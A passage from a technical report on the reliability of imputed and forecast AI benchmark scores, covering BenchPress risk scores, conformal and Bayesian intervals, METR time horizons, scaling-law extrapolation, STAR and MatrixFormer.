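An estimate has thin support if the target model has few known scores, no source model has a similar profile, or no other benchmark correlates with the one to be predicted. The first two conditions raised BenchPress's errors in the tests described earlier. Errors also grew when the researchers removed every benchmark whose correlation with the target benchmark was 0.85 or higher (p < 0.001). Removing all benchmarks on the same topic made no detectable difference, so a mathematics benchmark can have good support even if the table contains no other mathematics benchmarks.

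Support is hard to judge for a new release. Suppose the release has five seed scores, and 83 unrelated source models have scores on the same five benchmarks. There is about a two-in-three probability that at least one of the 83 will have a correlation with the new release above 0.95 or below −0.95 by chance. A close match on five scores is therefore weak evidence that a source model is a real peer.

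Even a real peer may resemble the target only on the benchmarks both have taken. T has close neighbours on A and B, so checking its support would not have revealed the error in its imputed score on C.

### BenchPress's reliability score

The reliability score combines both kinds of warning. A small neural network predicts the size of BenchPress's error in a cell from 16 measurements. Eight describe how much the predictors disagree, and eight describe support. The support measurements include the number of known scores for the model and for the benchmark, and the correlations with the closest peer and the closest benchmark.

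Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested the score by sorting randomly hidden cells by predicted risk and keeping only the safest ones. The median error was 3.10 points for the safest 60%, 2.51 for the safest 40% and 1.83 for the safest 20%. The combined score was better at identifying the safest 20% than disagreement or support alone.

Some of that improvement probably comes from benchmarks on which all models score about the same. Any method makes small errors on these benchmarks, and the network can identify them because its inputs include the spread of their scores. To separate this effect from real skill, one could compare the errors in the trusted cells with those from guessing each benchmark's average.

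The test may also make the reliability score look more accurate than it is. It made about 20,000 predictions from 2,604 known scores, so a typical score was hidden seven or eight times, in different random splits. The researchers trained the network on every split except the one being tested, and write that it learns a cell's risk "from other cells, not from its own error". But if the same cell was hidden in another split, the training data would include BenchPress's error on that cell from the other split.

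For frontier models, the bigger concern is that the network may underestimate the risk of error for strong models. One of the 16 measurements is the target's median known score. High-scoring models were easier to predict when scores were hidden at random, so the network has probably learned to associate a high median with low risk. At release, however, stronger models seemed harder to predict. The network could therefore underestimate the risk that a new frontier model's imputed scores are wrong, although having few known scores would raise the risk estimate. None of the measurements records the release date or how far the target lies outside the range of the source models.

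The release test could have settled this, but it checked only the estimates. So did the experiment on the age of source models.

### Conformal intervals use past errors

A prediction interval gives a range and the probability that the true value lies inside it. Recht (2026), in *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, complains that forecasters nearly always build these intervals by assuming a normal distribution and going two standard deviations either way. Conformal prediction sets the interval's width directly from the method's past errors, without assuming a normal distribution.

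Suppose a method has made ten predictions that someone later checked, with these errors in points:

0.4, 1.1, 1.9, 2.8, 3.9, 5.1, 6.6, 8.5, 11, 16

The method now predicts a score of 60%. If the new case is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from smallest to largest among the 11 errors. It therefore has a 9 in 11 chance, or 82%, of being no larger than the ninth error on the list, which is 11 points. An interval from 49% to 71% meets an 80% target. For a 90% target, the method has to use the tenth error, 16 points, which gives 44% to 76%. It can't give a useful 95% interval, because ten errors are too few to show how large the worst one in twenty would be.

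With *n* past errors and a target probability of $1-\alpha$, the method uses the error at place

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up.

The guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, because large past errors make the interval wide. But it requires the past and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability would be the same in any order. This is nearly true of cells hidden at random from one table, because only chance decides which are hidden, but not of a newly released frontier model, which is likely to differ from earlier ones.

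BenchPress divides each past error by the cell's risk score before ranking the errors, so a cell with twice the risk score gets an interval twice as wide. The table shows the full width of the intervals in points.

| Source of the risk score | 80% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only | 19.4 | 27.4 | 36.4 |
| Support only | 20.4 | 29.2 | 38.8 |
| Both | 19.6 | 27.0 | 35.4 |

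Combining the two kinds of warning hardly narrows the intervals, so it helps more with sorting the estimates. A 90% interval extends 13.5 points either side of the estimate, which is too wide for comparing leading models. If those models' scores on a benchmark are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 7 points, about 95% of them would fall within 13.5 points of their average, a range that can be calculated without any imputation.

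Zeng and Papailiopoulos also checked how often 80% intervals contained the true score in their experiment on 23 benchmarks, which varied the number of known scores. The intervals contained between 79.8% and 80.0% of the hidden scores every time. Their median width fell from 32.3 points with five known scores to 25.3 with ten and 23.0 with twenty. The intervals widened enough to stay accurate when fewer scores were known, but this test didn't use later releases either.

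### A stronger model breaks the guarantee

Suppose the ten errors in the example came from models within the source range, and errors for a much stronger model are three times as large. The tripled errors range from 1.2 to 48 points, and only six of them are 16 or less. The interval meant to contain the true score 91% of the time would then contain it about 60% of the time. A threefold increase is realistic for some methods, since the error of Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's regression more than quadrupled for stronger targets.

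BenchPress's errors seem to grow less. Its median error was 4.6 points on randomly hidden scores, and the corrected figure for new releases with five seed scores was about 6.4, or 1.4 times as large. If every error grew by that factor and the interval stayed the same width, a 90% interval would contain the true score 76% to 81% of the time, depending on how common large errors are. In practice, the risk score would also change the width. It might widen the interval because a release has few known scores, or narrow it because those scores are high.

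The guarantee also holds only on average. With 84 models that each have the same number of scores, the intervals could contain 92% of the scores for 79 models and only 58% for the other five, and still reach 90% overall. If those five are the new frontier models, the overall figure would not reveal that the intervals are unreliable for the models that matter most.

The errors in one model's imputed scores also tend to be in the same direction. If unlucky seed scores make a new model look weaker than it is, most of its imputed scores will be too low. The share of scores that fall inside their 90% intervals will therefore vary by model, from nearly all for some to far fewer than nine in ten for others.

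### Giving more weight to similar cases

Statisticians have a weighted version of conformal prediction for new cases that come from a different mix than the old ones. Each past error gets a weight *w*, which says how much more common that kind of case is among the new cases than among the old. Its share of the total is

$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{w_1 + \dots + w_n + w_{\text{new}}}$$

where $w_{\text{new}}$ is the weight of the new case itself. The method adds up the shares from the smallest error upwards until they reach the target probability, and uses the error at which that happens.

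Suppose that in the ten-error example, the errors of 8.5 and 16 points came from models nearly as strong as the target. Those two errors and the target each get a weight of 4, and the other eight errors each get a weight of 1, for a total of 20. Counting up from the smallest error, the cumulative share of the weight reaches 60% at 11 points and 80% at 16 points. The 80% interval therefore extends 16 points either side of the estimate instead of 11, and there is no longer a finite 90% interval. The intervals are wider because only two past cases resemble the new one.

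If no past case resembles the target, the method has nothing useful to weight. Suppose the new case has a weight of 100 and the ten old ones have a weight of 1 each. The past errors then make up only 9% of the total weight, so even a 50% interval has to cover the whole scale from 0% to 100%. That interval is a correct warning, but it gives no information about the score. If the source models include no cases of the target's kind, the ratio that defines the weight isn't finite.

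In practice, someone also has to estimate the weights, which requires knowing what new frontier models are typically like. One release with five scores doesn't provide enough information for that. If the estimated weights are too even, the interval will be too narrow and make the imputed score look more reliable than it is.

The method also assumes that only the mix of cases has changed, and that cases with the same measurements still have the same range of errors. A new training method can break this assumption. For example, a model trained mainly on mathematics could have the same seed scores as an older, more balanced model. The method would then give a high weight to the older model's small errors, even though they don't indicate how large the new model's errors will be.

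### Bayesian intervals assume the model is right

A Bayesian method starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and uses the data to update how probable each one is. The version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that Barry announced in November 2026 works this way and treats departures from each benchmark's S-curve as random noise. The index is the average of the plausible values for a model's capability, and Epoch AI reports it with a 90% interval.

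Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Each model's uncertainty interval describes its position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which have no uncertainty of their own because they fix the scale.

The intervals are wider for models with few results. On WeirdML, a model scoring around 50% gains about 2 percentage points per index point. Under Epoch AI's central assumption of 10 percentage points of noise, one such score gives a capability estimate with a standard error of 5 index points. Four scores on similar benchmarks reduce the standard error to 2.5, for a 90% interval of about 4 points either side. Sixteen scores narrow the interval to about 2 points either side. If the scores are near 95%, where the curve is flatter, the intervals are roughly twice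 as wide.

These calculations treat the benchmark curves as known, so the real intervals would be somewhat wider. Before seeing the data, Epoch AI treats all capabilities within a broad range as equally plausible, so a model with few scores gets a wide interval but isn't pulled strongly towards the average. The index requires at least four scores, so it gives no interval for many of the models whose capability is least certain.

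An interval for capability is also much narrower than one for a missing score. Even if we knew a model's capability exactly, noise of 10 points would give a prediction of 50% a 90% interval of about 34% to 66%. Estimating capability from only four scores widens that interval slightly, to about 32% to 68%.

All these intervals depend on the assumption that a model has a single capability and that the noise on each benchmark is independent. But a model that is unusually good at coding will score above its curve on most coding benchmarks. If its departures from the curves are correlated at 0.5, the 90% interval should be about 6.5 points either side with four scores and 6 points with 16. Assuming independence gives 4 and 2 points. Adding scores of the same kind therefore makes the calculated interval much narrower but the index only slightly more accurate.

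Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get a low index despite being very capable in their own field. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that a single number is the wrong way to describe a model's capabilities, or for arbitrary choices in the calculation, such as how to clip perfect scores.

Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, writes that where data is rare, the model's assumption "decides the answer." For example, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted several growth curves to METR's time horizons and predicted when those horizons would reach 125 years of human working time. A linear trend gave a 95% interval from June 2031 to October 2033, and a quadratic one gave July 2028 to March 2032. The two trends fitted the existing data equally well. Each interval is valid only if its curve is right,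 so neither includes the uncertainty about which curve to use.

### Measurement also weakens at the top of the range

Intervals can be very wide even when researchers have tested the model directly. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate. The model could already do most of the tasks, and few were long enough to show the limit of its ability. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

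Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. METR updated its tests in November 2026, adding tasks that would take people far longer and others that were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored these and judged none of them useful.

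Harder tasks can show where strong models still fail, but they bring other uncertainties. Cotra notes that METR more often has to guess how long the longest tasks would take people, because it hasn't timed anyone doing them. Open-ended tasks also need a human judge, so their scores depend partly on who the judge is.

An interval that treats the human times as exact leaves out their uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including it widened the intervals by 14%. But if the times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Testing more models on the same tasks wouldn't reveal this error, because every model's horizon depends on the same human times.

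The conversion from human time to difficulty can also be wrong. METR's original analysis assumed that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) relaxed that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

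## Can better methods or outside information repair the predictions?

Better methods and outside information can reduce the errors, but no test has yet shown reliable predictions for a current frontier model that is stronger than every model used to predict its score. Two experiments come close. In the first, curves fitted to weaker models predicted GPT-4's score to within about 2 points on one agent benchmark and 6 on another. In the second, a system that reads documents about each model predicted the scores of a leaderboard's 20 strongest models with an average error of 7.8 points.

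Unlike extra seed scores and augmented inverse propensity weighting, all the proposals below are meant to improve predictions without further testing of the new model.

### Extending a curve from weaker models to stronger ones

An observational scaling law is a curve that relates a few factors, calculated from standard benchmark scores, to scores on another task. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) fitted such curves to existing models instead of training a new series. It used scores for 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, the mathematics test GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. Three factors explained about 97% of the variance in these scores.

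1. Calculate the factors from the weaker models' scores on the standard benchmarks.
2. Fit an S-curve that turns those factor values into the weaker models' scores on the target task.
3. Calculate a stronger model's factor values from its own standard scores, and read its predicted score off the curve.

The predicted score, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

$$(1-h) + \frac{h}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta_1S_1+\beta_2S_2+\beta_3S_3)}}$$

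where $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are the model's factor values and the regression finds $\alpha$ and the $\beta$s. The number $h$ lies between 0.8 and 1 and allows for tasks on which even weak models score above zero.

Unlike BenchPress, this regression has no penalty that pulls an unusual model towards a flat profile. But it needs nearly complete data, and fewer than 1% of the standard scores were missing.

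In their main tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of the other 30. They chose four BIG-bench tasks known for sudden jumps in scores. The table compares their method with curves based on training computation alone. The errors are the square roots of the published mean squared errors, in points.

| Task | Error using benchmark factors | Error using training computation |
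|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 6 | 11 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 6 | 14 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 11 | 25 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 10 | 35 |

The curves extend well beyond the cutoff. On the curve for unscrambling words, a model as able as Llama 2 7B scores about 9%, and a Llama 2 model would need 14 times as much computation to score 50%. On the curve for Persian questions, a model of the same ability scores only 2%, and reaching 50% takes about 50 times as much computation. Two or three scores near the floor determine a curve poorly by themselves, but here the curve was also fitted to dozens of other models.

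However, a small, well-trained model can beat a larger but less efficient one, so some source models were probably stronger than some of the targets despite the limit on training computation. On the two arithmetic tasks, many models below the original cutoff already had nearly perfect scores, so the researchers lowered the cutoff for those tasks to a quarter of its original value.

The tests on agent benchmarks are stricter because the researchers held out the top-scoring 10% of models. The error was 1.5 points on AgentBench, where GPT-4 and Claude 2 were held out, and 6 points on AgentBoard, where only GPT-4 was. The held-out models led the rest by more than 10 points, so the tests required predicting above the range of the source models' scores. But there were only three predictions, and the researchers already knew the true scores.

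Ruan and colleagues also published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They report that the predictions were accurate. This is good evidence because nobody could have adjusted the curves to fit the new scores, but many of the 20 models were not at the frontier.

All of these tests predate reasoning models, and the researchers say their method did not yet cover heavier use of computation at answer time. The method also stops being useful once strong models all score near 100% on standard benchmarks such as GSM8K and HumanEval.

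### The same method on a sparse score table

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried observational scaling laws on the BenchPress table, where more than three quarters of the cells are empty. The method needs standard scores, so they first had to fill in the missing ones, which they did in two ways.

| Method | Median error in points |
|---|---|
| BenchPress | 4.63 |
| Scaling law, using the eight best-covered benchmarks | 5.94 |
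| Scaling law, after filling the whole table | 12.17 |

The last figure is worse than the 10.04 points from guessing each benchmark's average. BenchPress probably leads because it uses all of a model's known scores, whereas the scaling law uses only those in its standard set.

This comparison used randomly hidden scores, so most targets had equally strong models in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos write that the scaling law is the better choice when a stronger model has to be predicted from weaker ones alone, but they didn't test this. They could have fitted both methods to the weaker models in the table and compared the errors on the stronger ones. The claim is still plausible, since S-curves also extrapolated much better than weighted sums in Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's experiment.

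An S-curve also doesn't help if the true relationship has another shape, as in the example of the 20-step task.

### Language models that recognise the names

A language model may have information about a new release that isn't in the score table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this by asking GPT-5.5 to estimate randomly hidden scores. Each prompt gave the target model's known scores and five examples of similar models that had been tested on the same benchmark. One version of the prompt included the real names of the models and benchmarks, and the other replaced them with neutral labels.

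GPT-5.5's median error was 3.50 points when it could see the names, compared with 4.63 for BenchPress. With the names hidden, its error rose to 4.70, so it was no better than BenchPress at predicting from the numbers alone.

GPT-5.5 can use the names to work out what a benchmark tests, how hard it is and which developer made the model. It could also recall the published score. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, and 68 of the 84 models in the table came out before 2026, so GPT-5.5's training data could have included many of the hidden scores.

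Recall could explain the whole gain. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, exactly recalling about one score in six would lower the median error from 4.70 to 3.50 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that memorised scores may have contributed, but their single figure for all models doesn't show how much. Comparing the errors for models released before and after GPT-5.5's training cutoff would help separate recall from understanding.

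The distinction matters for a new release because there is no published score to remember. A language model trained before the release could still use its knowledge of the benchmark and of the developer's earlier models, but this experiment doesn't show how much that knowledge would improve its predictions.

### Adding documents to the statistics

*STAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prediction system on models too recent to appear in the training data of its language model. The data cover 28 benchmarks and 285 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. STAR makes each prediction in three stages.

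1. Collect documents about the model and the benchmark, such as model cards and technical reports. Those about the model must date from within eight days of its release, and a filter removes any benchmark scores.
2. Convert the text into numbers and add them to a factor model, which then gives an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty.
3. Have GPT-5.1 compare the estimate with the scores of related and similar models, and propose an adjustment.

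STAR multiplies the adjustment by a confidence between 0 and 1 and adds the result to the statistical estimate. The factor model predicted that InternVL3-78B would score 95.65% on a general image-understanding test, although its predecessor had scored 88.4% and models of similar size between 86.8% and 88.2%. STAR lowered the estimate to 88.65%, within 0.15 points of the true score.

The main test used 194 models released before January 2025 to predict the scores of 91 newer ones. GPT-5.1 had no web search, and the paper gives its knowledge cutoff as September 2024, so its training data could not have included the newer models' scores. The table shows the average error, in points, as more of the newer models' scores were hidden.

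| Share of scores hidden | Known scores per new model | Standard factor method | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | about 10 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 60% | about 7 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 80% | about 3.5 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| 95% | about 0.9 | 8.2 | 5.7 |

The second column follows from the number of hidden scores. Wang and colleagues give higher averages, such as 1.4 in the last row, but these seem to assume that every model had scores on all 28 benchmarks.

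The retrieved documents helped most when few scores were available, as is usual on release day. The language model was not enough by itself. With 95% of scores hidden, predictions from written descriptions alone had an average error of 16.6 points. When GPT-5.1 adjusted the statistical estimates, the error was 5.7 points with the retrieved documents and 6.9 points without them, slightly worse than making no adjustment.

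This dependence on documents could weaken predictions for proprietary frontier models, whose developers often don't disclose details such as model size. Of the sources STAR searched, the most helpful was Hugging Face, which mainly hosts openly released models.

### STAR's results for stronger and unfamiliar models

Wang and colleagues also held out three groups of models with no known scores at all. The table gives average errors in points.

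| Held-out group | Standard factor method | With text added | Full STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 strongest models | 12.4 | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| 30 models trained on human preferences | 10.3 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| 10 mixture-of-experts models | 8.6 | 9.6 | 7.7 |

The first row is a direct test of predicting stronger models from weaker ones, and outside information reduced the error by more than a third. The paper doesn't give the 20 models' release dates, so some of their scores may have been in GPT-5.1's training data. But most of the improvement came from adding text to the factor model, before GPT-5.1 adjusted the estimates.

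An average error of 7.8 points is still too large to compare leading models. The experiment also doesn't show how the error depends on a model's lead over the source models, or how much a few seed scores would have reduced it.

The rank correlations make the predicted rankings look better than they are. STAR's predictions have a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true scores once the paper's rescaling is undone. The standard factor method reached 0.85 even though it had no scores to tell the 20 models apart, so much of the correlation probably comes from some benchmarks being easier than others.

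Outside information can also mislead, as the last row shows. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each piece of text, but the factor model had learned from descriptions of models that use their whole network. Adding text descriptions made the factor model's predictions worse, and only the later adjustment brought the error below that of the standard method.

GPT-5.1 could also adjust a prediction for the right reason but by the wrong amount. AKI-4B was Sony's first vision-language model. GPT-5.1 proposed lowering its estimated score on a test of Chinese culture by 6 points, noting that Sony had no record in Chinese-language AI. STAR's final prediction was 41.3%, but the true score was 25.7%.

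STAR can also estimate scores on a benchmark that no source model has taken, which BenchPress can't do. With every score on a visual mathematics test hidden, STAR's average error was 11.3 points, compared with 39.9 for the standard factor method. Its error was 12.1 points for three Chinese-language benchmarks and 19.4 for three tests of reading text in images. The Chinese result may understate STAR's error on new benchmarks, because English versions of two of the three stayed in the table. None of these experiments tested predictions on a new benchmark for a held-out group of stronger models.

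### Forecasting from release dates

Another approach is to forecast how good the best models will be on a given date. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways to do this. The simplest fit an S-curve directly to benchmark scores against release date or training computation. The others first predict a general measure of ability, then use an S-curve to convert it into a benchmark score. These measures include the main factor across benchmarks and a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models.

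The researchers tested the methods on 38 models, each time using older models to predict the scores of newer ones. The table gives root-mean-square errors in points for the newer models that were at the frontier of this group.

| Starting from | Directly | Through Elo rating | Through main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training computation | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

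A model counts as frontier for its release date if no earlier model did better, so the first row is another test at or above the top of the source range. But this test is easier than predicting a real release, because the researchers chose the models after seeing their results, whereas on release day nobody knows whether a new model will set a record on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on.

A model's own scores predict a missing score better than its release date does. In a separate test on all the newer models, predicting the remaining benchmark from the main factor, calculated from each model's other benchmark scores, gave an error of 6.8 points, compared with 14.6 points using release date alone.

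Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks for January 2026. They made one forecast assuming a simple set of tools and another assuming the best publicly known setup.

| Benchmark | Simple setup | Best public setup |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; 1 equals a human expert) | 0.73 | no forecast |

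The newer models in Amin's data, released up to early 2026, scored at most 81% on SWE-bench, about 6 points below the forecast for the best setup. That error is smaller than the back-tests would suggest for a forecast almost a year ahead. A specialised setup may have scored higher than the results Amin lists, which would make the error smaller still.

Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts were too high, which is surprising because they had warned that the forecasts might be too low. They had left out the gains from letting models generate more reasoning before answering.

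Developers' published scores can't be used to test the simple-setup forecast, because scores depend heavily on the choice of tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' own tools and 62.2% with the best public setup.

The RE-Bench forecast was much less certain. The researchers expected models to match the human experts around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

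Even an accurate forecast of this kind can't replace imputation. It predicts the best score on a given date, so it assigns the same score to every frontier model released that day, whatever their strengths. It is mainly useful for checking imputed scores. If an imputed score is far above or below the trend, either the model is unusual or the estimate is wrong.

### A completion model trained on artificial tables

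MatrixFormer, the method that reduced large errors on the BenchPress table, is a neural network meant to complete tables in general. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* describes how researchers generated more than a million artificial tables, hid some of the cells and trained the network to fill them. The network then fills a real table without further training.

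This avoids two of BenchPress's assumptions. The number of factors varied across the artificial tables, so the network doesn't assume there are two. In some tables, whether a cell was hidden depended on its value, and most tables had some rows or columns with very few known cells, as a new release's row does.

The researchers compared MatrixFormer with kernel ridge, a regression based on the correlations between benchmarks, on four datasets of benchmark scores. They split each dataset's models into ten groups, held out one group at a time, and revealed the held-out models' scores on up to 15 selected benchmarks. The table gives root-mean-square errors with 15 benchmarks selected, in standard deviations of each benchmark's scores.

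| Score table | Models | Cells filled | MatrixFormer | Kernel ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPress, February 2026 version | 83 | 34% | 0.907 | 1.179 |
| Nine collections merged | 118 | 31% | 0.608 | 0.717 |
| MTEB (text-embedding models) | 263 | 77% | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| MMLU, by subject | 5,452 | 100% | 0.290 | 0.271 |

MatrixFormer did better on the two sparse tables, and kernel ridge did slightly better on the two dense ones. MatrixFormer also gained more from extra scores on the merged table. Increasing the number of selected benchmarks from 5 to 15 lowered its error from 0.763 to 0.608, and lowered kernel ridge's from 0.788 to 0.717.

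When 15 benchmarks are selected from a sparse table, most models have scores on far fewer than 15 of them. In the BenchPress table, a typical model would have about five of these scores if the selected benchmarks were as well covered as the rest. The error of 0.907 may therefore be based on a realistic number of seed scores, but it is still large.

In one group in the merged table, a held-out model's seed score was 15 standard deviations above the average on a benchmark for which only two source models had scores. Kernel ridge's error for that group rose to 1.41, while MatrixFormer's was 0.72. This suggests that one extreme seed score distorts MatrixFormer's predictions less than kernel ridge's, which would be useful for a frontier release. It doesn't show that MatrixFormer can predict extreme scores on other benchmarks.

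The researchers did not choose the groups by strength or release date. Because they held out every model once, the strongest model in each table must have been among the targets, but it has little effect on an average over the whole table. Sorting the existing predictions by the held-out models' strength would show whether the errors are larger for stronger models.
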